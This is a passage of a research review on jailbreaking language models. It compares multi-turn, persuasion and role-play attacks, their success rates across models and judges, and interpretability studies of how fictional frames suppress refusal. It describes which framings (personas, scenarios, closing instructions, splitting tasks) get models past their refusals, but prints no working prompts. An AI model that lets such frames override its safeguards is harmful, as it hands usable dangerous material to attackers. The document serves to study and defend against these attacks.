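A newer attack needs few turns even when more are available. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker model to choose from 40 persuasion techniques and adjust its choice after each reply, over at most five turns. They tested it on four open models of seven to nine billion parameters, with 543 requests each, and its success rate averaged 87.3%.

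Between 63% and 71% of requests succeeded on the first turn, depending on the target model. These first-turn successes made up roughly two thirds of all successes on Mistral-7B and five sixths on Llama-3.1-8B. The median success came on the first turn for all four models.

The training rewarded early success by dividing the judge's score by the turn number, so a success on the first turn earned five times as much as the same success on the fifth. Feng and colleagues argued that this would not turn the method into a single-turn attack, because a well-trained model would refuse a request made without any build-up. But their results show that a persuasive first message often works on these models. Over the course of training, attacks came to succeed about one to three turns earlier on average, so the attacker apparently learned to put into one message what it had previously spread over several.

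Later turns still helped, and on Mistral-7B they helped more than repetition can easily explain. On that model, 63.2% of requests succeeded on the first turn and 91.0% within two, so the second message succeeded on about 75% of the requests that had failed on the first. If the second message were just another attempt of the same kind, it should have done no better than the first, and probably worse, because the easiest requests had already succeeded. Either the earlier exchange helped or the attacker chose a better approach after seeing the refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the second message succeeded on only about a third of the remaining requests, and the third message on about 7% of those still left.

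The study also compared PsychJail with ten other methods. The six multi-turn methods among them had average success rates from 5.8% to 86.2%. ReNeLLM, which uses a single prompt, averaged 63.6%, higher than two of the six. It had also outperformed ActorAttack in the Foot-in-the-Door tests.

### Search budgets, retries and judges

*MT-JailBench* measures how much of each method's success depends on the size of its search. Its researchers ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first as originally designed, with up to 50 exchanges with the target, and then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter standard that required three judges to agree. The five include two attacks not yet described in this report: Chain of Attack, which steers the conversation by how close its meaning is to the forbidden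 request, and X-Teaming, which uses several attacker models to plan and revise the conversation.

These are the results on GPT-4o:

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
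| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorAttack | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo rose from fourth place to first once the conditions were equal, and Chain of Attack fell from first to third. Requiring three judges to agree probably misses some real successes, since one mistaken judge is enough to reject a result. The last column is therefore better for comparing attacks than for estimating how often they work. Crescendo's rate rose slightly with fewer exchanges, but this is probably noise.

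ActorAttack's success rate fell by more than half, from 64.8% with the larger budget to 30.8%, when it could no longer start again with a new actor. Three independent tries at 30.8%, one for each actor in the original design, would succeed at least once 67% of the time, close to the measured 64.8%. The same calculation gives 39% for GPT-5, where the measured rate was 35.2%. Fresh starts could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the two budgets. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues similarly found that success rose with each added actor and then levelled off. They attributed the rise to a better chance of finding a route that works.

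Another test in *MT-JailBench* supports the same conclusion. Repeated runs of Crescendo's single fixed strategy, with the usual randomness in the attacker model's writing, eventually did about as well as runs that each used a different planned strategy. However, every run was a whole conversation, and *MT-JailBench* has no single-prompt condition. It can therefore show that repetition inflates the results of multi-turn attacks, but not that repeated single prompts would do equally well.

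*MultiBreak* (2026) compares conversations with single prompts that have the same harmful aims, allowing one attempt at each. The conversations succeeded more often, but all the single prompts came from one automatic generator, so the result may partly reflect the quality of its prompts.

### Where the results conflict

The results disagree most about Foot-in-the-Door, which succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-4o in the comparison with repeated requests, but on 17.6% in *MT-JailBench* when three judges had to agree. The choice of judge explains most of this gap. The number of turns can't explain it, because both tests allowed about ten, and the attack reached 79.3% within that limit when scored by its own judge. The comparison with repeated requests used a single GPT-4o judge. A lenient judge is more likely to misread a partly harmful reply than a direct refusal, so some of escalation's large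 lead may come from replies that a stricter standard would reject.

How much later turns matter depends mostly on what the attacker puts in the first one, and they matter much less when it already makes the request. A PsychJail opening contains a persuasive version of the request. The screenplay prompts similarly contained the whole scene, and three further messages added only three points. MRCJ begins with mild material. Across the ways the researchers spaced its steps, its success rate on Llama-3 was never above 2% after the first step and was between 20% and 96% after the last.

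The evidence also conflicts on whether the attacker needs to read the replies. In *MT-JailBench*, the two attacks that did best under equal conditions both write each message after seeing the last reply. Replacing Crescendo's way of writing messages reduced success more than changing any other part. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tested versions of X-Teaming with the same limits on turns and retries. On GPT-4o, a fixed plan succeeded 54% of the time, and an attacker model that read the whole conversation succeeded 82% of the time. On the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash, the rates were 27% and 47%. The more adaptive version also had more plans to choose from, so reading the replies may not account for the whole gain.

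However, *SEMA* (2026) trains an attacker to write all its messages in advance, and reports higher success with one attempt than any rival method it tested. The attacker might learn in training what other methods have to learn from the target during the conversation. Even SEMA's success rate kept rising with more attempts.

Differences between models explain some of the remaining disagreement. Mild conversation was enough to break the Vicuna models and nearly enough for Qwen2, while Llama-3 complied much more often when the turns escalated. The evidence on newer models is thinner, since neither the ordering test nor the compression test included a model from after 2024. In *MT-JailBench*, which used a small budget and three judges, the five attacks succeeded against GPT-5 between 7.6% and 25.2% of the time.

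Length alone is the least convincing of the three explanations. Repeated attempts account for a large part of many published success rates, and for nearly all of ActorAttack's gain from a bigger budget. Escalation has a real effect on some models beyond that of length and repeated attempts, most clearly on Llama-3, but its size is uncertain because no experiment here compares an escalating conversation with an equal number of fresh single prompts of similar quality. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) partly does this by giving single-turn attacks roughly as many calls to the target as its five-turn attacks. A full test would also use the same attacker model and judge for both, and keep the model's refusals out of the fresh attempts.

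## How success rates differ between models, tests and judges

The experiments that try to separate escalation from repetition mostly used models from 2024 or earlier. Tests published in 2026 cover newer models, with success rates from below 10% to above 95%. That range comes partly from real differences between models and partly from the choice of requests, the number of attempts and the judge.

### Cisco's test of closed models

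Cisco, a network equipment company, ran one of the broadest of these tests. It also sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published in May, reports the results for 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, tested without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would add.

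Each of the 15 models received 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total. The multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks, about 466 per model on average, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows nine of the models. For the Nova models, the single-prompt rate is the multi-turn rate minus the published change.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Change in points |
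|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |

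The other six models, four versions of Claude and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, had multi-turn rates between 12.2% and 16.2%.

The models rank differently on the two tests. Single prompts succeeded almost equally often on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn success rate, although about a third of the single prompts worked on it. Single-prompt scores alone were therefore a poor predictor of how these models handle a persistent user.

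The exact order among the more resistant models is uncertain. Conley and Chang estimate the margin of error for a success rate p measured on n attacks as

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a 13% success rate over 466 attacks, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the test cannot distinguish Claude Haiku 4.5 at 13.5% from GPT-5.4 Mini at 12.2%. The true margin is probably wider because the 6,986 attacks came from 1,456 conversations, and attacks within one conversation may tend to succeed or fail together. If each conversation counted as a single observation, the margin would be nearly seven points. The share of conversations with at least one success could also be higher than the published rates, which count individual attacks.

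The difference between the columns does not measure the effect of adding turns, because the two sets of prompts appear to differ in content. An attacker in a conversation can do everything that a single prompt can do, so the rates for the Nova models should not have fallen by 26 to 35 points if both tests had used the same requests. The single prompts succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialized advice, and some of them were prompt injections. The multi-turn categories included murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a hidden system prompt. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal, and their main conclusion, that one score does not predict the other, still holds.

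The two Grok rows are easier to interpret because they show results for the same model under the same attacks. The multi-turn success rate was 45 points lower with reasoning mode on. People who use Grok through another company's application may be unable to tell which mode they have.

Conley and Chang also compared five multi-turn strategies. Role play and persona adoption succeeded most often, at 29.9%, and Crescendo least often, at 20.0%. The choice of model mattered far more, with a gap of 80 to 89 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models within each strategy. The role-play category covers personas in general, so its higher success rate is only weak evidence about stories.

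With all models combined, success rates by subject ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats (54 attacks) to 61.3% for murder (75 attacks). These rates depend on what the test counted as success, which is unclear from the report. Conley and Chang took their success labels from Cisco's existing testing process and did not recheck them or describe the judge, so a murder scene with no practical detail might have counted.

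### Attempts, turns and subjects in MultiBreak

*MultiBreak*, also from May 2026, contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. Its researchers ran the scripts on five smaller models. Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini each scored the replies.

| Target model | One attempt, Llama Guard | One attempt, GPT-4o-mini | Ten attempts, Llama Guard | Ten attempts, GPT-4o-mini |
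|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3% | 26.6% | 96.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 48.0% | 95.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8% | 80.4% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 93.8% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% | 89.0% | 88.5% |

After one attempt, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini rank the five models' vulnerability in nearly opposite orders. DeepSeek is the most vulnerable according to Llama Guard and the least vulnerable according to GPT-4o-mini.

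Repeated attempts raise every success rate, but by less than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. With a 26.6% chance per attempt on DeepSeek, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 95% of the time, but the measured rate was 77.9%. Some scripts evidently work on most attempts, while others almost never do.

These rates are high partly because the researchers selected attacks that worked. They trained attacker models to write conversations, tested the conversations on four open models, and generally kept only those that succeeded for at least three quarters of the combinations of model and judge. The table therefore shows how well attacks that had already worked on some models carry over to others, rather than how often a newly written attack works.

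A smaller test gives some idea of the difference. The researchers gave their trained attackers 50 new requests and did not retrain them.

| Target model | Original single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Success rates were between 15% and 21%, far below those for the main collection. The requests were different, so selection may not explain the whole gap. Conversations raised the success rate on all three models, but going beyond six turns added only one or two points on two of them and lowered the rate on Llama. With 50 requests, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

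The main comparison looks more favourable to long conversations. Their advantage over single prompts grew with the number of turns, reaching 44.8 points for six-turn conversations in one kind of harm. However, the researchers took that figure from the five kinds of harm where single prompts had done worst. Starting from the lowest single-prompt scores tends to produce a large gain, even if some of those scores were low by chance.

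Across the five models, the scripts succeeded at least 79% of the time for high-risk medical or financial advice, computer intrusion, phishing and child abuse. The lowest rates, around 60%, were for harms such as manipulation by an AI system. The selection process also raised the share of high-risk advice from 8% of the original requests to 25% of the final collection, and lowered the share of fraud from 20% to 9%. An overall success rate from *MultiBreak* therefore gives extra weight to high-risk advice, which many models give fairly readily.

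Against GPT-5, a separate set of 880 conversations designed to break GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 32.4% of the time with Llama Guard as the judge and 54.9% with GPT-4o-mini.

### The model alone and the model with its filters

A jailbreak that gets past a model's refusal training can still fail against a finished product, which has other protections. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra* describes three layers: trained refusals, classifiers that run alongside the model, and later detection of misuse.

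OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two jailbreak tests of the model without its production safeguards. One test uses fixed prompts about biological threats, violence and cybersecurity, all written by attacker models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training. The other test uses multi-turn attackers that change their approach in response to the model's answers.

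OpenAI's multi-turn test measures whether a model avoids giving unsafe help in every one of a set number of attacks. A model with a 98% chance of resisting each attack would resist all of 50 independent attacks only 36% of the time.

According to the system card, Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models on both tests. The multi-turn attackers were quite different from those used in training, which makes the improvement on that test more convincing than a gain on familiar attacks would be. The comparison on the fixed prompts is less even because the attacker models wrote them to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly.

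*Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The attack success rate against Astra may be lower than the remaining 8.5%, because a model can give a safe answer without refusing. If OpenAI chose these requests because they had worked on older models, the comparison with Sol overstates the improvement.

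OpenAI does not report separate results for attacks that used a story in either of the system card's jailbreak tests, so it is unclear how much of Astra's improvement extends to fiction. OpenAI also deliberately ran both tests without the production filters, which the tests by Cisco and Unit 42 left out too. These tests are useful for measuring refusal training, but a person attacking the finished product could succeed much less often.

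### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The table brings together results on some recent models, including a few from earlier sections. Dates are those of publication.

| Model | Date | Attack | Turns | Attempts | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2026 | Five multi-turn methods (*MT-JailBench*) | At most 10 exchanges | Retries but no restarts | Three judges, all in agreement | 7.6–25.2% |
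| GPT-5 | May 2026 | Scripted conversations (*MultiBreak*) | 2–6 | 1 | Llama Guard | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 | May 2026 | Scripted conversations (*MultiBreak*) | 2–6 | 1 | GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2026 | Fan fiction registers (Luo and colleagues) | 1 | 1 per register, averaged over 12 | At least two of four judges | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | May 2026 | Mixed strategies (Conley and Chang) | Several, limit not stated | About 4.8 attacks per conversation | Not described | 73.4% |
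| GPT-5.4 | May 2026 | Mixed strategies (Conley and Chang) | Several, limit not stated | About 4.8 attacks per conversation | Not described | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2026 | Mixed strategies (Conley and Chang) | Several, limit not stated | About 4.8 attacks per conversation | Not described | 11.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Cyber jailbreak requests (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 8.5% not refused |

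The success rates in the three rows for GPT-5 range from 7.6% to 54.9%. Comparing just one of these rows with one for another model could therefore make GPT-5 look either safer or more dangerous than that model.

The difference between the two Gemini rows may also come from the tests rather than from Google's models becoming less safe between versions 2.5 and 3. Luo and colleagues sent fixed prompts in twelve registers for each of about 30 requests, while Cisco used a different set of requests and let its attackers adapt over several turns. The Astra row covers a single subject and counts refusals instead of harmful answers. Only the three rows from Conley and Chang come from the same test, and even their success labels are hard to assess.

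Researchers do not yet have a common standard. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and found that organizations differ in their procedures, assumptions about the attacker, attempt limits and judges. They also examined ten leading models and found no broad safety test that developers had applied consistently across them.

### How judges misread fiction

Attacks are harder to judge when the response is fiction. A judge that reacts to a grim tone could count a story as a successful attack even if it contains nothing usable. It could also mark an affectionate letter home as safe because it reads like harmless fiction, even if it contains the full pie recipe.

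In the fan fiction study, the attack success rate on the same replies ran from about 53% to 69%, depending on which of four judges scored them. The judges were the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard, another open safety classifier called WildGuard, and GPT-5.4-mini using the StrongREJECT scale. The study's overall rate of 73.1% is higher because it counts any reply that at least two judges flagged, and different pairs of judges flagged different replies.

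Disagreement was greatest on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where two judges gave the same verdict only 53% of the time on average. That is even weaker agreement than it sounds, because judges can agree by chance. If two judges each call a random 90% of replies harmful, they will agree 82% of the time without reading anything. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The average for Gemini was 0.085. Luo and colleagues think that its literary style fooled the HarmBench classifier, which gave Gemini an unusually low success rate.

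An expert read 200 of the replies without seeing the automatic verdicts, to find out which way the judges erred. The combined judges had labelled half of these replies successes. The expert counted a reply as a success only if it contained harmful, usable material that addressed the request, so a story with no operational detail was a failure.

The expert agreed with 99 of the 100 successes, but also counted 48 of the 100 supposed failures as successes. On these replies, the judges very rarely labelled empty fiction as a harmful answer, but often failed to flag usable material. The HarmBench classifier missed 87 of the expert's 147 successes, WildGuard 63, Llama Guard 60 and GPT-5.4-mini 36.

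If the same error rates held for every fan fiction reply, the true attack success rate would be about 85% rather than 73.1%. This estimate is rough because it depends on one person's reading of a sample chosen to balance successes and failures. Still, it is evidence against the idea that most of the replies the study counted as successes were dark stories with no harmful content.

The finding may not apply to other studies, because a judge's instructions affect which mistakes it makes. The judges in the humanities benchmark had to label uncertain cases unsafe, which would shift their errors in the opposite direction, toward labeling safe replies unsafe.

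Human checks in *MultiBreak* also found that a judge's accuracy depends on the target model. For DeepSeek, the published statistics are consistent with a sample of 149 replies, 134 of which people labelled harmful. If so, Llama Guard flagged 109 of the harmful replies and nine of the 15 harmless ones, while the GPT judge flagged only five of the harmful replies and none of the harmless ones. For GPT-4.1-mini, the GPT judge matched the human labels 91% of the time and Llama Guard 79%.

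The DeepSeek sample may be unusual, since the GPT judge flagged about 3% of it but 26.6% of the full test. The paper also names two different GPT models as this judge. Even so, neither judge was consistently better.

Success rates for GPT-5 also varied widely between judges. For conversations from CoSafe, an older collection, the rate was 0.6% with Llama Guard as the judge and 51.9% with GPT-4o-mini. Across the five collections compared, GPT-4o-mini's rates stayed between 42% and 55%, while Llama Guard's ranged from 0.6% to 32.4%. GPT-4o-mini's ratings may have depended more on the subject of the conversation than on what GPT-5 disclosed. Without a human check of those replies, it is impossible to tell how many were harmful.

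### Whether jailbroken answers are correct and useful

An answer can seem usable and still be wrong. For example, most judges would accept a pie recipe with exact quantities, a baking time and a confident tone even if the model had confused salt with sugar. The StrongREJECT scale gives higher scores to answers that are specific and convincing, which invented answers can also be.

The fan fiction attack's success rate stayed high under a stricter standard of detail. Luo and colleagues tried several thresholds for the StrongREJECT score, and raising the threshold from 0.125 to 0.375 lowered the overall success rate only from 75.8% to 69.1%. The expert's reading also suggests that many replies contained real detail. But one person read replies about sixteen kinds of harm, and the study does not report that anyone checked whether the instructions would work.

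Evidence is mixed on whether earlier attacks produced useful output. Most of GPT-4's replies to the Scots Gaelic attack and much of its hacking code had no practical use, but human red teamers recovered some biosecurity knowledge from a model trained to forget it.

Correctness also matters more for some harms than others. A harassing message or a false news story causes harm by being convincing, so a fluent reply may be all the attacker needs. A technical procedure has to work, and a beginner may not be able to spot its mistakes. Success rates that combine these harms therefore mix answers that are dangerous as written with answers that may be useless in practice.

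Researchers can measure correctness safely by using harmless material with known answers. For example, they could train a model to refuse to give a particular pie recipe, use a story to get the recipe anyway, and compare the result with the original. Asking an unrestricted model for the recipe directly and making the same comparison would show whether the story made the answer worse.

### Cases outside tests

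In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign against multiple organizations. The attackers falsely told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate cybersecurity firm. This is a fictional frame without a plot, similar to the research and classroom settings that Ntais's attacker model wrote.

The attackers also divided the work into smaller tasks that looked innocent on their own, so the case can't show how much the false scenario contributed, but it does show that people outside laboratories use such frames for serious purposes. A success rate only partly describes that risk, because a determined group can keep trying and needs only one approach to work.

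Long conversations can also weaken a model's safeguards when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew. It was writing about people in distress, who may talk to a model for hours.

The Astra system card describes related tests, in which OpenAI gave the model difficult conversations about self-harm and violence. Typically, no single message in these conversations reveals the danger, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI reports significant gains over earlier models on all of these tests.

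## What changes inside a model when a fictional frame removes a refusal

An attack success rate is based only on a model's replies. With an open model, researchers can also record the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, compare the numbers for a refused request with those for the same request inside a fictional frame, and alter them to see whether the reply changes. Outsiders can't do this with closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, so this research covers open models, most of them small.

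### Hidden states and the refusal direction

A language model passes each token of a text through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called a hidden state. In Llama-3-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. A token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it.

A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the points for two kinds of request tend to lie apart, researchers can subtract one group's average from the other's to get an arrow between them, called a direction. They can then measure how far a new hidden state lies along that direction, or move it further along and see what the model writes.

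Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this method on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed

$$\mathbf{r}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each μ is the average hidden state for one set of instructions. They did this at every layer, for each of the last few tokens before the reply, and kept the direction that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

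Removing this direction from every hidden state largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The direction does not account for all refusal. After the researchers permanently edited Llama-2 7B so that it could no longer represent the direction, 79.9% of HarmBench requests succeeded without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). With the model's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, only 22.6% succeeded. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities, and finds that they have different directions. Pushing a model along any of these directions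 produced a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, but removing directions left several components of refusal in place.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The refusal direction does not show whether a jailbroken model has failed to detect the harm. The models in the 2024 study refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered most of the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both.

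Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by looking at a model's mistakes, namely harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded hidden states in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two places. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last of the fixed markers that a chat system adds after the request to show that the model's turn has come. For a hidden state h, they calculated

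$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{A})-\cos(h,\mu_{B})$$

Here μ_A is the average state for refused harmful requests, μ_B is the average for answered harmless ones, and the cosine measures how closely two states point the same way. A positive score means h is closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the end of the request, the mistakes grouped mostly by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still looked like other harmful requests. At the end of the markers, the mistakes grouped by whether the model answered or refused, so the same request looked like the harmless ones that the model answered. Removing the markers lowered Llama-3's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

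In a further test, the researchers asked the models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. When they pushed the hidden states of harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the answers tended to change to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction mostly left the answers at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changed the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mainly made the model more likely to write refusal phrases.

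Zhao and colleagues then examined successful jailbreaks. With some attack templates, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. The harmfulness score still classified all the successful template attacks as harmful on the two Llama models, but only 53.5% of them on Qwen2. It classified 41.6% of the successful persuasion attacks as harmful on Llama-2, 65.0% on Llama-3 and 75.0% on Qwen2.

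Zhao and colleagues call this score the model's "belief" about harm, which overstates what a position relative to two averages can show. Still, the pattern resembles the ReNeLLM result, in which GPT-4 often complied with prompts it had classified as harmful. Both results suggest that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

### A harmful request inside a role play

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) looked for the same separation when a frame surrounds a request without hiding it. They wrote a harmless partner for each of 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, keeping the topic, grammatical form and requested output the same. If the forbidden request were for the bakery's secret pie recipe, its partner might ask for a pie recipe that the bakery had published.

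They put both versions into four frames: an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, an exercise in which security staff play the attacker, and a historical case study. The frames are professional role plays without a plot, closer to Ntais's research settings than to a screenplay. The target models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B.

Without a frame, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. With a frame, they refused 0% to 10.4% on average across the four frames.

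The researchers then compared hidden states at two places, the request itself and the markers that open the model's turn, just before it starts to write. At each place they averaged the states for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for their harmless partners. Call this difference r without the frame and δ with it. The projection score is

$$\rho=\frac{\langle\boldsymbol{\delta},\mathbf{r}\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2}$$

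The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in δ and r and adds the results, and the denominator does the same for r with itself. The paper also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong along its original direction as it was without the frame, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction.

For example, suppose hidden states had only two numbers and r was (4, 0). If δ was (3, 1), the score would be 12/16, or 0.75. If δ was (0.4, 1), it would be 1.6/16, or 0.1. In the second case, the harmful and harmless requests would still differ, but mostly in a new direction.

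The table gives the average scores in the last quarter of each model's layers. It covers only requests that the model refused without a frame.

| Model and requests | At the request, refusal removed | At the start of the answer, refusal removed | At the start of the answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
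| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B, AdvBench | 0.76 | 0.07 | no cases |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmBench | 0.88 | 0.09 | no cases |

When a frame removed the refusal, the difference inside the model between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but was weak at the start of the answer. More of the difference remained at the start of the answer when the model still refused. The researchers call the proposed link between the request and the start of the answer a "safety relay", and the drop "safety-relay attenuation". Qwen3 has no scores in the last column because the frames removed all of its refusals.

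Some of the groups in the last column are very small. Under the military frame, for instance, Qwen2.5 still refused only two AdvBench requests. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only frames that left at least 5, 10 or 20 refusals, and measured both groups against the same reference direction. The gap remained on all three models, with both sets of requests.

### What a weaker signal can mean

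The fictional frames removed most of the measured difference whether or not the attack succeeded. Even when the model still refused, the score where the answer begins was only 0.26 to 0.40, compared with 1 by definition without a frame. The loss was somewhat larger when the model complied. These scores are not enough to conclude that the model recognizes the harm and then ignores it.

The score at the request is also strong partly because many of a frame's instructions come after the request, and later text cannot change the hidden states of earlier tokens. The hidden state where the answer begins, however, can reflect the whole prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison therefore doesn't isolate a failure to pass information from the request to the start of the answer.

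The score is also hard to interpret because it measures the difference between harmful and harmless requests. That difference shrinks if the frame makes the harmful request look harmless or the harmless one look harmful. The second is realistic for frames about threats and attacks. When harmless requests were given the scenario and closing instructions from the security exercise, a judge labelled 31.4% of Llama's replies as harmful and only 14.3% as useful. If a model is preparing much the same security report in both cases, its internal states might well be similar, whatever had happened to its safety training.

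### How persona, scenario and instructions combine

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each frame into three parts: the persona and its assignment, the scenario wording around the request, and the closing instructions about the task, rules and output. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests, without changing the requests. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

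| Parts of the frame | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Adding each part separately to a plain request raised harmful compliance by 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 percentage points, about 22 in total, while adding them all together raised it by 66. Testing each part alone would have greatly underestimated the effect of the complete frame. A defence trained only on personas or only on scenarios could also fall short against the combination, which may affect the model in ways that neither part does alone.

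The results with Qwen3 included are similar. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7, and adding the persona to both raised it by 12.4.

As with the stories told over several turns, getting past a refusal did not guarantee usable material. The models refused about equally often when a prompt combined a persona with a scenario as when it combined a scenario with instructions, but the second combination produced harmful answers 15 percentage points more often.

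The judge marked about 16% of the replies in this experiment as uncertain. Even if those labels were all wrong in the same direction, the scenario and the instructions would each still increase harmful compliance when added to the other. The persona's effect is less certain, because its 12.4-point increase could become a decrease.

### Changing the hidden states

To test whether losing part of the harmful–harmless difference contributes to failed refusals, the researchers left the framed prompt unchanged and added back the part that the frame had removed, in the hidden states where the answer begins. They call this edit "repair". On AdvBench requests, at the best settings they found, repair restored refusal in 100% of the affected cases for all four frames on Llama-3.1, and in 71% to 100% on Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

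These are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, and the researchers used the same requests to build and test each edit. In Qwen3, repair raised refusal by 99.2 points for the security exercise but by only 0.2 for the military briefing. The experiment shows that the states just before an answer can control refusal, but not that the same signal controls it in every model and frame.

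A second kind of edit targeted one part of the frame at a time. To counter the scenario, for instance, the researchers shifted the model's internal states towards their average when the scenario was absent. They chose the settings on one set of requests, measured the effects on another set, and applied the same edit to the harmless partners. The table shows the effect of countering the scenario when the closing instructions were also present, averaged over two frames and two layers.

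| Model | Change in harmful compliance | Change in refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 points | +33.5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 points | +87.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 points | +13.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 points | +0.3 points |

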